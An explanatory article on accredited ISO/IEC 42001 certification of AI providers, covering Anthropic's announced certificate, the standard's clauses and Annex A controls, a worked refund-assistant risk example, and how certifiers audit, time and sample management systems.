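# Accredited certification of AI providers: what a certificate shows and what it does not

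## What certification and accreditation mean

Certification is a written statement by an independent body, after an audit, that something meets the requirements of a named standard. Companies have long used it to vouch for things customers cannot easily inspect, such as how a factory controls quality or how a software firm protects data. AI companies can now seek certification for how they manage their AI work. The standard they use is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Bissell (2024) described it as one of the most widely anticipated standards in decades. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives for developing, providing or using AI.

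On 13 January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained such a certificate. The issuer was Schellman Compliance, an American audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Each of the three has a different role, and the terms for these roles have fixed meanings.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines the basic vocabulary. Its umbrella term, "conformity assessment", means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. The standard also classifies assessments by who carries them out.

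In first-party checking, an organisation examines itself or its own product, as when an AI developer reviews its own procedure for handling incidents. An internal audit is still first-party if a consultant runs it on the developer's behalf and under its control.

In second-party checking, the checker has a user's interest in the result. A bank that sends its staff to examine an AI supplier before signing a contract is a second party, and so is an outside firm that does this for the bank. ISO/IEC also counts consumer organisations as second parties, as well as regulators who enforce product laws on the public's behalf.

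A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what is being assessed. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, classes their work as third-party. ISO/IEC defines independence fairly narrowly, as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and warns readers not to confuse the labels "first party", "second party" and "third party" with the legal parties to a contract. A certifier can therefore be hired and paid by the company it audits and still be a third party. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, quote a stricter definition from the research literature on AI audits, under which a third-party auditor has "no obligation or contractual relationship to the audit target". Such a certifier would fail that test, but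 "third-party" on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the looser ISO/IEC meaning.

### Certification, accreditation and the chain of parties

An audit produces evidence and an evaluation of it. Someone then reviews that work, decides whether the organisation has shown that it meets the requirements, and, if it has, issues a statement saying so. ISO/IEC calls issuing this statement "attestation". It is called a declaration when a company attests to its own product or system, and certification when a third party does the attesting. There is no special term for second-party attestation.

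Accreditation is also third-party attestation, but it applies to the bodies that do the checking. It formally demonstrates that a body is competent, impartial and consistent in performing particular tasks. Accreditation bodies accredit certifiers, and certifiers certify AI providers, so a provider that advertises itself as "accredited to ISO 42001" is using the wrong word. ISO/IEC notes in the same definitions that none of these attestations is a legal guarantee. A customer who was harmed after relying on a certificate would need another basis for a claim.

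ISO and IEC write the standard but do not issue certificates. No company can be "certified by ISO", although the phrase often appears in marketing. National accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* makes clear that ISO does not.

The certifier audits the provider and issues the certificate. An accreditation body assesses the certifier against the international rules for certifiers, chiefly ISO/IEC 17021-1. Several accreditation bodies may accredit the same certifier. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced in March 2026 that ANAB had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, after the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Dutch Raad voor Accreditatie had done the same. Accreditation bodies must also meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011 (British edition, BSI 2017). Their international association is the Global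 Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI). It succeeded the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ceased operations on 1 January 2026, according to a notice above IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021).

Certifiers do not have to be accredited. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves that decision to each firm, and ISO cautions that a firm without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. But no accreditation body has confirmed such a firm's competence, so the word "accredited" in Anthropic's announcement is informative. A buyer can check a claim of accreditation in CertSearch, an international database that lists only accredited certificates, or by asking the certifier or the accreditation body.

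### Systems, products and people

A certificate's value to a buyer depends first on what the certifier examined. A product certificate covers the product itself. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of EnergyStar, the American programme for the energy efficiency of household appliances. Certificates for people attest to an individual's skills. Their certifiers work under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17024, and ANSI's *Global trends in the certification of persons* examines its use across 49 accreditation bodies. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs part of its work. The most common kind, ISO 9001, covers quality management, and a factory can hold it whatever it makes.

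ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO 9001, is a standard for how an organisation manages its processes. When Cihon and colleagues surveyed AI certification programmes and proposals in 2021, they found schemes for AI systems, individuals and organisations, but none for the management of processes. ISO/IEC 42001 filled that gap two years later. A company that sells several AI models can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate does not attest to any individual model.

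Software buyers often also ask for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, and is not a certificate.

### The audit, the report, the certificate and the badge

People use "the certification" to mean four different things, including the audit and the audit report. During the audit, auditors read documents, interview staff and look at records. They record their findings in the audit report, including any requirement the company did not meet. The report goes to the company, which normally keeps it confidential.

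The certificate is the short public document. Bureau Veritas, a large French certifier, issued IBM a one-page certificate for information security under another standard, ISO/IEC 27001. It lists the company's name and address, the standard and its edition, the certificate number and the scope, which covers IBM's software, infrastructure, consulting, support, research and internal IT. It also cites, by version and date, IBM's Statement of Applicability, the document in which a company lists the controls it applies and justifies those it leaves out. Bureau Veritas states that it has audited the management system and found it "in accordance with the requirements". The certificate gives no further detail about the result, so a reader cannot tell whether IBM passed easily or had to fix a dozen weaknesses first.

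The last item is the badge, a logo on a website or sales slide. ISO reserves its own logo for itself, its members and its technical committees, so a certified company has to ask its certifier for a mark to display. The badge is what most customers see, but it gives the least information. It often omits the scope, so customers can't tell which part of the business the auditors looked at.

Anthropic posted its certificate and an overview of the standard on its Trust Center, a web page for customers' security and compliance questions. It did not list the audit report there. This is the usual practice, and it means outside readers can see that Anthropic was certified but not what the auditors found.

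### Why buyers want certificates

A buyer choosing an AI provider knows far less about it than the provider's staff do. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and Cihon and colleagues base their case for AI certification on it. The buyer has to judge which providers are good before signing a contract (a selection problem) and then check whether the chosen provider is doing what it agreed to do (a monitoring problem). A provider can exploit both problems by charging for care it does not take.

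Examining the product more closely solves only part of this problem. Some qualities show up only over many observations or at great cost. Cihon and colleagues, following earlier work on certification, call these credence attributes. For example, a single customer sees too few cases to judge whether a model treats groups of people evenly, though an organised assessor could collect enough. Other qualities can't be observed from outside. The paper calls these Potemkin attributes, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Whether a company tested a system thoroughly before release is one of them, because a customer may not be able to tell a well-tested product from a lucky one. Finding out requires inside access to the company, which an auditor has and a buyer usually lacks. Management-system certificates mostly cover Potemkin attributes.

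An auditor's access helps the buyer only if the certificate then separates good providers from bad ones. It does so when a bad provider finds it harder to obtain. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a buyer sorts providers into careful and careless. By the ordinary rules of probability,

*odds that a certified provider is careful = odds before seeing the certificate × (share of careful providers who hold one ÷ share of careless providers who hold one).*

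In a hypothetical market where half of all providers are careful, the odds that a given provider is careful are one to one. If 60% of the careful providers and 20% of the careless ones hold the certificate, the odds for a certified provider are three to one, or a 75% probability. If 60% of both groups hold it, the odds stay at one to one and the buyer learns nothing. The calculation doesn't depend on the certificate's price, so a cheap audit that careless providers fail is more informative than an expensive one that every provider can afford and pass.

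Careless providers may lack a certificate because they applied and failed, or because they never applied, knowing how much they would have to change. Cihon and colleagues draw advice from research on older certificates that addresses both cases. They recommend qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence, since applicants can write their documents to please an assessor. Assessments should be repeated so that a company cannot improve for the first one and then relapse. Failing should hurt the applicant's reputation or sales. They also warn against making the process onerous, because good providers may then stay away, which would make a certificate weaker evidence that a provider is careful.

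Some of the studies cited in the same paper found that firms with higher revenues adopt certification more substantively, because they have the resources to meet the criteria. If passing depends on money, the certificate partly separates rich providers from poor ones, and a small, careful developer looks worse than it is. A certificate may also be a good signal that a company has orderly procedures but a poor signal that its models are safe, if companies with dangerous models can set up those procedures as easily as anyone else. Cihon and colleagues call this sort of problem means-ends decoupling, where a certified company meets the criteria but the criteria do not achieve what the scheme's designers wanted.

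### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic opened its announcement by saying it had achieved "accredited certification" under ISO/IEC 42001:2023 "for our AI management system". It named Schellman and ANAB further down, and anyone can check each of these details.

Other sentences reach further. The headline has the company achieving certification "for responsible AI", which is not something the standard offers, since its subject is the management system. Anthropic also described the certificate as "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks from its AI systems. That is close to what a certifier attests, apart from the adjective "comprehensive". (In ISO/IEC's vocabulary "validation" is the name of a separate activity, which confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended use. Anthropic was using the everyday word.)

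The announcement then lists key elements of the framework: policies and processes, testing and monitoring, transparency measures, and assigned roles and oversight. It describes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as part of Anthropic's own framework and does not claim that Schellman tested a model, though a hurried reader could infer this from seeing the phrase beside an outside auditor's name. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining the characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Auditing the system under which a company tests its products is a different activity.

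Anthropic also hoped that the certificate would give partners and the public further assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety". Commitment is clearly a Potemkin attribute, and no certifier attests to it. The certificate is evidence of commitment only to the extent that a less committed developer would have found it harder to get one.

Anthropic called itself one of the first frontier AI labs to hold the certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had already announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, covering four of its AI services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It is harder to say how many organisations have followed. The latest edition of the ISO Survey, the official yearly count, is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, and reports accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025. Global ACI's October 2026 announcement of the *ISO Survey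 2025* gave a total of more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards covered, with separate figures for only the three largest, led by ISO 9001 with 1,611,729. No official figure for ISO/IEC 42001 has been found elsewhere. Subtracting the three largest leaves roughly 330,000 certificates for all the other standards, which is a very loose upper limit on the number for ISO/IEC 42001.

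## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an AI provider

ISO/IEC 42001 is about fifty pages long, and roughly twelve of them contain the requirements that every certified provider must meet. These requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, after three short clauses on scope, references and definitions. Annex A lists 38 controls, and Annex B gives guidance on each one. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a test before release or a human check on certain answers. National editions carry the same text. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) is identical to the international original, and European standards bodies approved the ISO/IEC wording unchanged in March 2026.

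The clause numbers and much of the wording also match ISO's other management-system standards, so a company that already has a system for quality or information security can build on it. *TVS Sidekick* (2025), a paper on an AI assistant at the logistics company TVS SCS UK, reports that the company began by mapping the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 onto its existing management systems. It also brought its existing processes for data management and cybersecurity into line with the standard.

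### Context and leadership

Clause 4 requires the provider to identify the external and internal issues that affect its AI work, such as laws, contracts and competitors, and to decide whether climate change is one of them. It must also consider what each AI system is for and what role the provider plays, since a company may develop one system and only use another. It lists the parties with an interest in its AI work, finds out what they require, and decides which of those requirements the management system will address. The main result is a written scope for the management system, which the provider sets itself and may limit to a single division.

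Clause 5 requires top management to produce an AI policy. The policy must suit the company's purpose, give a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Staff must know about the policy, and it must be available to outsiders "as appropriate". Top management must also provide resources and assign responsibility for making sure the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance. If the management system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part, so the head of a division can satisfy this clause without the chief executive.

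### Planning: risks, treatment and impact

Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. The provider first sets AI risk criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, and lets each provider adopt a narrower view suited to its sector. For guidance, it refers to a separate document, ISO/IEC 23894, which ISO describes as customisable to any organisation.

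The provider then needs a documented process for AI risk assessment. In that process it

- identifies the risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives;
- assesses what would follow for the company, for individuals and for societies if each risk came about;
- assesses how likely that realistically is, where this applies;
- sets a level for each risk, compares it with the criteria, and ranks the risks for treatment.

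The provider must design its AI risk assessment process so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results. This makes a provider's assessments comparable with its own earlier ones, but different providers can use "high" to mean different levels of risk.

The provider next decides how to treat each risk and which controls that requires. It compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one, and adds its own where the annex does not cover a risk adequately. The order matters because the controls are supposed to come from the risks, with Annex A as a cross-check. The provider then produces a risk treatment plan and a Statement of Applicability. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place, which puts on record a decision that companies might otherwise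 leave vague.

The AI system impact assessment starts from the people the system affects, not from the company's objectives as the risk assessment does. The provider must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must take account of the technical and social setting and the law in the places where the system runs. It must also record the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

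Under Annex B's guidance on impact assessments, a provider should consider whether the system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, or their human rights. The areas of impact on individuals include fairness, privacy, safety, accessibility and financial consequences. Children, older people, people with impairments and workers may need specific protection. For society, the guidance covers matters such as energy use, access to jobs and loans, election misinformation and medical diagnosis. ISO published a separate standard on impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in 2025.

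Clause 6 does not limit the assessment to systems that could have a high impact, although *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it that way. But the guidance lets the provider's own procedures state when an assessment is needed, which may have much the same effect as that limit. The provider also decides whether anyone outside sees the result.

Finally, clause 6 requires the provider to set AI objectives. The provider must document and monitor them, and they must be measurable "if practicable". Its plan for reaching them must set out the work, the resources, the person responsible, the completion date and how the provider will judge the outcome.

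### Support, operation, evaluation and improvement

Clause 7 requires the provider to work out what skills its people need, make sure they have them and keep evidence of this. The provider must make staff aware of the AI policy and of what happens if they don't conform to the management system's requirements. It must decide what to communicate about its AI management, when and to whom. It must also control who can read or change its documents, track which version is current and decide how long to keep them.

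Clause 8 requires the provider to carry out what it planned under clause 6. The provider must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed, and keep the results. It must verify that its risk treatments work and revise those that don't. It must also control outside products and services that matter to the management system. This is a large part of the work for many AI companies, because their products run on models that other companies train and update.

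Clause 9 requires the provider to decide what to measure, how and when, and to keep the results as evidence. The provider audits itself at planned intervals, choosing auditors who can be objective, and top management reviews the whole system. Clause 10 covers improvement and nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. The provider corrects the failure and deals with its consequences. It then looks for the cause, checks whether similar failures exist or could occur elsewhere, and reviews whether its remedy worked. It keeps records of the failure and its response.

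These clauses refer throughout to "planned intervals" without specifying their length. A provider could plan to reassess its risks every quarter or every three years, although a significant change should prompt a provider on the three-year schedule to reassess sooner.

### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that secondary sources agree on the total of 38 controls but disagree on how many belong to each group. The Academy, which sells audits of suppliers' AI claims, declined to publish a breakdown for that reason. The standard's own table shows how many controls are in each group.

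| Group in Annex A | Controls | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with the company's other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of resources in general, data, tools, computing and people |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | The process, its records, effects on individuals and groups, effects on society |
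| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Development objectives and processes, requirements, design records, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents, event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User information, a channel for reporting harm, incident plans, reporting duties |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use; keeping to the intended use |
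| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

Most of the controls are a sentence long and require the provider to define, document or establish something. The control on testing, for example, requires the provider to write down how it will verify and validate its AI system, and to set criteria for when and how to apply those checks. The provider can choose the tests. Only two controls include a minimum. Operating plans should at least cover monitoring, repairs, updates and support, and the provider must keep event logs at least while the system is in use. Both minimums concern activities, and no control contains a figure for how well a system has to perform.

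The guidance in Annex B is longer and more concrete than the controls in Annex A. For reporting concerns, for instance, Annex A requires only a process, while Annex B adds confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with powers to investigate, quick escalation to management and protection from reprisals. ISO/IEC labels both annexes normative, which makes them part of the standard proper, and clause 6 obliges the provider to consider the guidance. But Annex B uses "should" where Annex A uses "shall". According to its opening, the guidance does not suit every situation, and a provider may modify it or implement a control in its own way. A provider that sets up a reporting process without anonymity does not have to justify that choice in its Statement of Applicability.

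A provider must justify leaving out a whole control and give reasons for the controls it includes, including any it has added itself. Acceptable reasons for leaving a control out include that a risk assessment found it unnecessary and that no outside rule requires it. The provider may exclude a control altogether or only for certain systems. A firm that buys all its AI from other companies might leave out the controls on responsible development.

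A provider can use its Statement of Applicability to exclude controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, but not the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Google, which holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app, tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". This is correct for Annex A, but clauses 4 to 10 are mandatory and overlap with the annex in places. A provider that excluded the controls on AI policy, roles and impact assessment would still have to write an AI policy, assign roles and assess impacts under clauses 5 and 6.

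Exclusions are a weak point because they rest largely on the provider's own risk assessment. If the provider underestimates a risk, it will also find fewer controls necessary, and its Statement of Applicability will still be consistent with its risk assessment. Outsiders can rarely check the exclusions because the certificate does not list them. Tesseract Academy therefore advises buyers to ask for the Statement of Applicability, or at least for the list of excluded controls.

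### An example: wrong advice about refunds

Suppose a company sells online retailers a customer-service assistant built on another firm's language model. The assistant sometimes answers shoppers' refund questions wrongly, such as by telling a shopper that she cannot return a coat when she can, or by promising money that the retailer does not owe. All the figures below are invented.

The company first needs a criterion. Annex B suggests basing acceptable values on expert advice and a comparison with existing practice without AI. The retailers' own staff give wrong refund advice about once in 200 answers. The company decides that its assistant should do better and sets a limit of one wrong answer in 500, or 0.2%.

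For the risk assessment, it puts 2,000 refund questions to the assistant and finds 30 wrong answers, a rate of 1.5%. With 40,000 refund questions a month, that means

*40,000 × 0.015 = 600 wrong answers a month, against a ceiling of 40,000 × 0.002 = 80.*

The impact assessment also covers who bears the cost. Half of the errors deny shoppers a refund they are due, which averages £40. If nobody corrects these errors, shoppers lose about £12,000 a month, and those who do not know their rights are probably the least likely to complain. The risk is far above the criterion, so the company has to treat it.

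The provider chooses two controls. The assistant may answer only from the retailer's current refund policy, and a second program compares each answer with that policy and passes doubtful ones to a human agent. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language models, explains how such checks work. The program scores an answer by how far the reference text supports its claims, and flags it if the score is below a threshold. In the paper's example, a medical guideline supports three of an answer's four claims, so the answer scores 0.75. It goes to a reviewer if the threshold is 0.85, but would go straight to the user if the threshold were 0.70. Developers set the threshold for each deployment by weighing false alarms against missed errors. *LAAF* treats this as both a technical decision and one for which someone should be accountable.

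In the refund case, the company makes a named product manager responsible for the error rate and the threshold. She repeats the test with the controls in place and finds 3 wrong answers in 2,000, or 0.15%, which would mean about 60 a month. The director in charge approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk.

Three errors in the sample are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the true rate could easily be as high as 0.4%, twice the ceiling. A larger test would narrow the range, but the standard doesn't specify a sample size. It requires methods that ensure "valid results", and the company has to decide what that means.

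By now the company's file on the risk contains the criterion, both assessments, the test results, the treatment plan with the director's approval, and the entries in the Statement of Applicability for testing, human oversight and event logs. To follow Annex B, the company would also tell the retailers about the assistant's limits and give shoppers a way to report bad advice.

The product manager then checks a sample of logged answers every month. In the fourth month the error rate jumps to 0.9% because one retailer has extended its return period from 30 days to 60 and the assistant is still quoting the old policy. The company has missed its own requirement, so it follows clause 10. It switches off refund answers for that retailer and contacts the shoppers it misinformed. It finds that nobody was required to tell it about policy changes, and that two other retailers also have outdated policies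 on file. It changes its contracts to require notice of policy changes, updates its risk assessment and checks the following month whether the errors have stopped. A new version of the underlying language model could cause errors just as easily, so the company treats each supplier update as a significant change and repeats the test.

The standard set out every step in this sequence, but the company chose its own criterion, objective, test method, sample size and threshold. A competitor with a ceiling of 2% could have sold the original assistant, with its 600 wrong answers a month, and kept equally complete records. No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 rules this out, though an auditor might have questioned the 2% figure, and consumer law or a retailer's contract might have stopped the sale.

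### Should the standard set thresholds?

One argument for leaving out numerical thresholds is that very different organisations use the standard. ISO offers it to companies, public agencies and charities of any size and in any industry, and Annex D mentions health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy. An error rate that is tolerable in refund advice would be too high for a system that reads cancer scans and far too strict for one that suggests films. A single threshold for all uses would be meaningless, and a separate one for each use would make the fifty-page standard many times longer.

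A second reason is that the technology changes quickly, while committees take years to revise a standard. The 2023 edition was still current in 2026. Tests and limits written for the models of 2023 would be out of date by now, and providers would be spending money to pass them. A requirement to choose suitable tests, and to review the choice, can remain useful through several generations of models.

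The standard's openness also lets those with the authority to set limits do so. Dhiman notes that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, to contracts or, in the European Union, to law. The EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices and high-risk uses. A private standard that set its own limits could conflict with such a law, or with different laws in different countries.

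Critics object that the standard sets no minimum level of safety. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI in systems that control physical equipment, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 assigns no technical security levels to a system's components. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risks, adds that the standard has no taxonomy of AI failures and no way to quantify a system's exposure to risk. A buyer comparing two certified providers' risk registers could not tell from the ratings which product was riskier.

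A provider may be able to loosen its own threshold after a system fails to meet it. Annex B advises a provider whose system fails its criteria to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", and the performance requirements are among the things it may reconsider. A company whose assistant exceeds the 0.2% ceiling can improve the assistant or, with a documented reason, raise the ceiling.

Providers allowed to set their own thresholds may also set none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies that AI developers write for themselves. One policy said that systems should be deployed only if their safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks". It scored 0% for quantitative deployment thresholds because it gave no figure for how effective the safeguards had to be. Such policies are separate from ISO/IEC 42001, which requires more than a promise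 from a certified provider. But the standard requires the provider's objectives to be measurable only "if practicable", so a certified provider might also avoid committing to a number.

The argument from variety is a good one against a universal error rate, but a much less convincing one against any minimum requirement. ISO/IEC could let the provider choose the number and still require it to publish that number, or to show that its test was large enough to support the claim. Neither rule would depend on the industry or the current state of the technology, but the standard includes neither. Under the present edition, a retailer that wants a minimum requirement has to put one in its contract. If the contract sets the one-in-500 ceiling and the company adopts it in its management system, as clause 4 allows, the ceiling becomes a requirement that the company can be found to have missed.

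## How the audit is done and who checks the auditor

Suppose the company with the refund assistant now applies for a certificate. Its certifier has to follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) contains the rules for auditing management systems of every kind. ISO reconfirmed this edition in 2020 and has not yet replaced it, though a further review closed on 5 March 2026. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds rules for audits of AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form India's accreditation body uses to vet certifiers, reproduces most of both standards clause by clause.

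### Application and scope

The company states in its application which activities the certificate should cover, where it operates and which processes it outsources. It must also disclose whether a consultant helped with the management system and, if so, who. The certifier checks that it has the right people for the job. It may decline the application, but it has to give reasons.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a provider set its own scope, but ISO/IEC 42006 limits this choice. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the Statement of Applicability reflects this. The refund company could hardly have the design of its assistant certified without including the monitoring of live answers, though it could leave out a separate product. The language model it rents from another firm is partly outside its system, so the company's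 risk assessment has to cover that connection.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how its controls work. It then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. This rule matters for AI developers because they guard their models and training data closely. But the certifier itself judges what counts as adequate, and the standard's certificate template has no line for what the company withheld.

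### How long the audit takes

Certifiers count audit time in auditor-days of eight hours, so two auditors who work for three days use six. Before ISO/IEC 42006 there was no international minimum specific to AI. The new standard has a table, which JSA's *JIS Q42006*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft national edition, reproduces in full. The certifier starts from the number of people who work on the AI life cycle and from the company's role. A producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products that use AI. A provider supplies such products or services, and a user uses them. These are some of the rows, in auditor-days for a first audit:

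| People working on the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

Audit time grows far more slowly than company size. A producer with 10,000 people on AI work gets less than six times as much audit time as a producer with ten, so its auditors see a much smaller share of its work.

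The headcount includes employees and contract staff, with part-timers counted in proportion to their hours, and excludes outside service providers. But Sensiba, an ANAB-accredited certifier, tells clients to count third-party vendors as well, which could lengthen an audit.

The certifier then adjusts the figure for the number of regulatory frameworks, AI systems, high-risk or sensitive uses and supplier contracts, and for any controls the company has added to those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. JSA gives a worked case. An AI producer has 125 people on AI work and one AI system, which it uses in the car industry. It operates under two sets of rules, for instance Japanese and European, gets some of its training data from two suppliers, and has added two controls of its own. The table gives 12 days. The second set of rules adds one day and each extra control adds a tenth of a day. Supplier contracts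 add nothing until there are more than five. The total is

*12 + 1 + (2 × 0.1) = 13.2 auditor-days.*

The yearly surveillance audits should take about a third of the initial time, or 4.4 days each, and the renewal audit at least two-thirds, or 8.8 days. Normally at least 70% of the calculated time should go on the audit itself, with the rest for planning and writing up. For the initial audit of the producer in the example, that is about nine days. The standard calls this "on-site" time, but auditors may do some of it by video call or remote access if the certifier has first analysed the risks of doing so.

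In another of JSA's cases, an employer with 10,500 staff uses an AI system to track everyone's working hours and efficiency. Only the 427 people who work on the AI life cycle count towards the audit time, which is 12 days. The guidance treats one sensitive use as already included in the basic figure, so tracking the other 10,000 or so people does not add to the audit time.

ISO (2025) makes the table binding but labels the worked cases as guidance. The guidance also offers a second method, in which the certifier scores the business and its AI systems, then looks up a percentage to add or subtract. For a similar producer with 125 people, this method increases the time by 10% to 50%, to a total of 13.2 to 18 days. A certifier could defend a figure at either end of that range if it recorded its reasons.

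The refund company's first audit takes 8.5 auditor-days if it has 40 people on AI work, counts as a producer and has nothing that calls for an adjustment.

### Stage 1: documents and readiness

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. They use these to understand how the company designed its management system and whether it is ready for stage 2. The certifier reviews their written report before deciding whether to go on.

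The auditors also tell the company about any weakness that they might grade as a nonconformity in stage 2. Suppose the refund company has a good procedure for internal audits but has never carried one out. The auditors would raise this, and the certifier could postpone or cancel stage 2. The gap between the stages must take account of the time the company needs to fix such weaknesses. The warning helps the company, and it helps customers too if the company really fixes the problem. But a clean result in stage 2 may follow a stage 1 that found weaknesses.

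### Stage 2: practice

In stage 2 the auditors find out whether the company does what its documents describe. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists three ways to gather evidence: interviews, observation, and review of documents and records. At the refund company, an auditor might ask the product manager how she would notice a rise in the error rate, watch her check a sample of logged answers, and then ask for the reports from earlier months.

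Auditors often learn the most by examining a past failure. In the company's fourth month, the assistant quoted an out-of-date returns policy and the error rate jumped to 0.9%. An auditor can check the files to see whether the company switched off refund answers for the retailer, as it was supposed to, and whether it contacted the shoppers, changed its contracts and updated the risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system.

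The auditors must also determine whether the company has identified the controls it needs and achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. If the 0.2% ceiling is one of those objectives, they must look at both the measured error rate and the procedure for measuring it. But the measurements will usually be the company's own. Neither standard requires the auditors to put 2,000 refund questions to the assistant themselves. They also don't audit the company's compliance with the law, although they must know the law on AI and judge whether the management system can keep the company compliant.

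### What a sample can miss

No audit team can read everything in eight and a half days. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" and does not give a sample size. Suppose that 5% of the records in a large file are faulty and an auditor draws *n* of them at random. Each record has a 95% chance of being sound, so

*chance of finding no faulty record = 0.95ⁿ.*

If one record in twenty is faulty, an auditor who checks 10 at random has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. The auditor would need to check 59 records to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if only 1% of the records were faulty. In the refund company's bad month, an auditor who read 25 random answers would have had about an 80% chance of finding no wrong ones.

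A short series of records is easier to audit because the auditor can check every one. If the product manager skipped her check in one month out of twelve, an auditor who asks for three of the monthly reports at random has a 75% chance of missing the gap, but one who asks for all twelve will find it.

In practice auditors choose their samples by judgement, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the result, and the formula only illustrates the limit of what a small sample can show. Judgement may do better or worse than random sampling. An auditor who knows that a retailer has just changed its policy will go straight to that retailer's answers, and may find in five records a problem that a random sample of fifty would miss. But company staff normally guide the auditors around, and an auditor who lets them pick the files may see only the company's best work.

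Auditors must tell the company, at the closing meeting and in the audit report, that they worked from a sample, but the certificate template does not include that warning. One remedy is to write sampling rules for particular industries. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes a trial by the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the national accreditation body. One lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. For riskier uses, SCC recommends pairing the standard with industry schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already do.

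### Nonconformities and the decision

When auditors find an unmet requirement, they record a nonconformity against that specific requirement and set out the evidence. They may not record it as an "opportunity for improvement" instead. They also may not suggest the cause or the solution, because they would then have to judge their own advice at the next visit.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Suppose the auditors find two nonconformities at the refund company. The product manager missed one monthly check, which is probably minor. The company also did not repeat its test when the supplier released a new version of the language model, although its own rules treat every such update as a significant change. That could well be major, because the error rate might have risen without anyone noticing.

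The company has to analyse the cause of each nonconformity and propose a correction. If a nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before issuing a certificate. If the certifier can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to carry out stage 2 again. If a nonconformity is minor, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan for correcting it. A newly certified company may therefore still have minor nonconformities that it and its certifier both know about.

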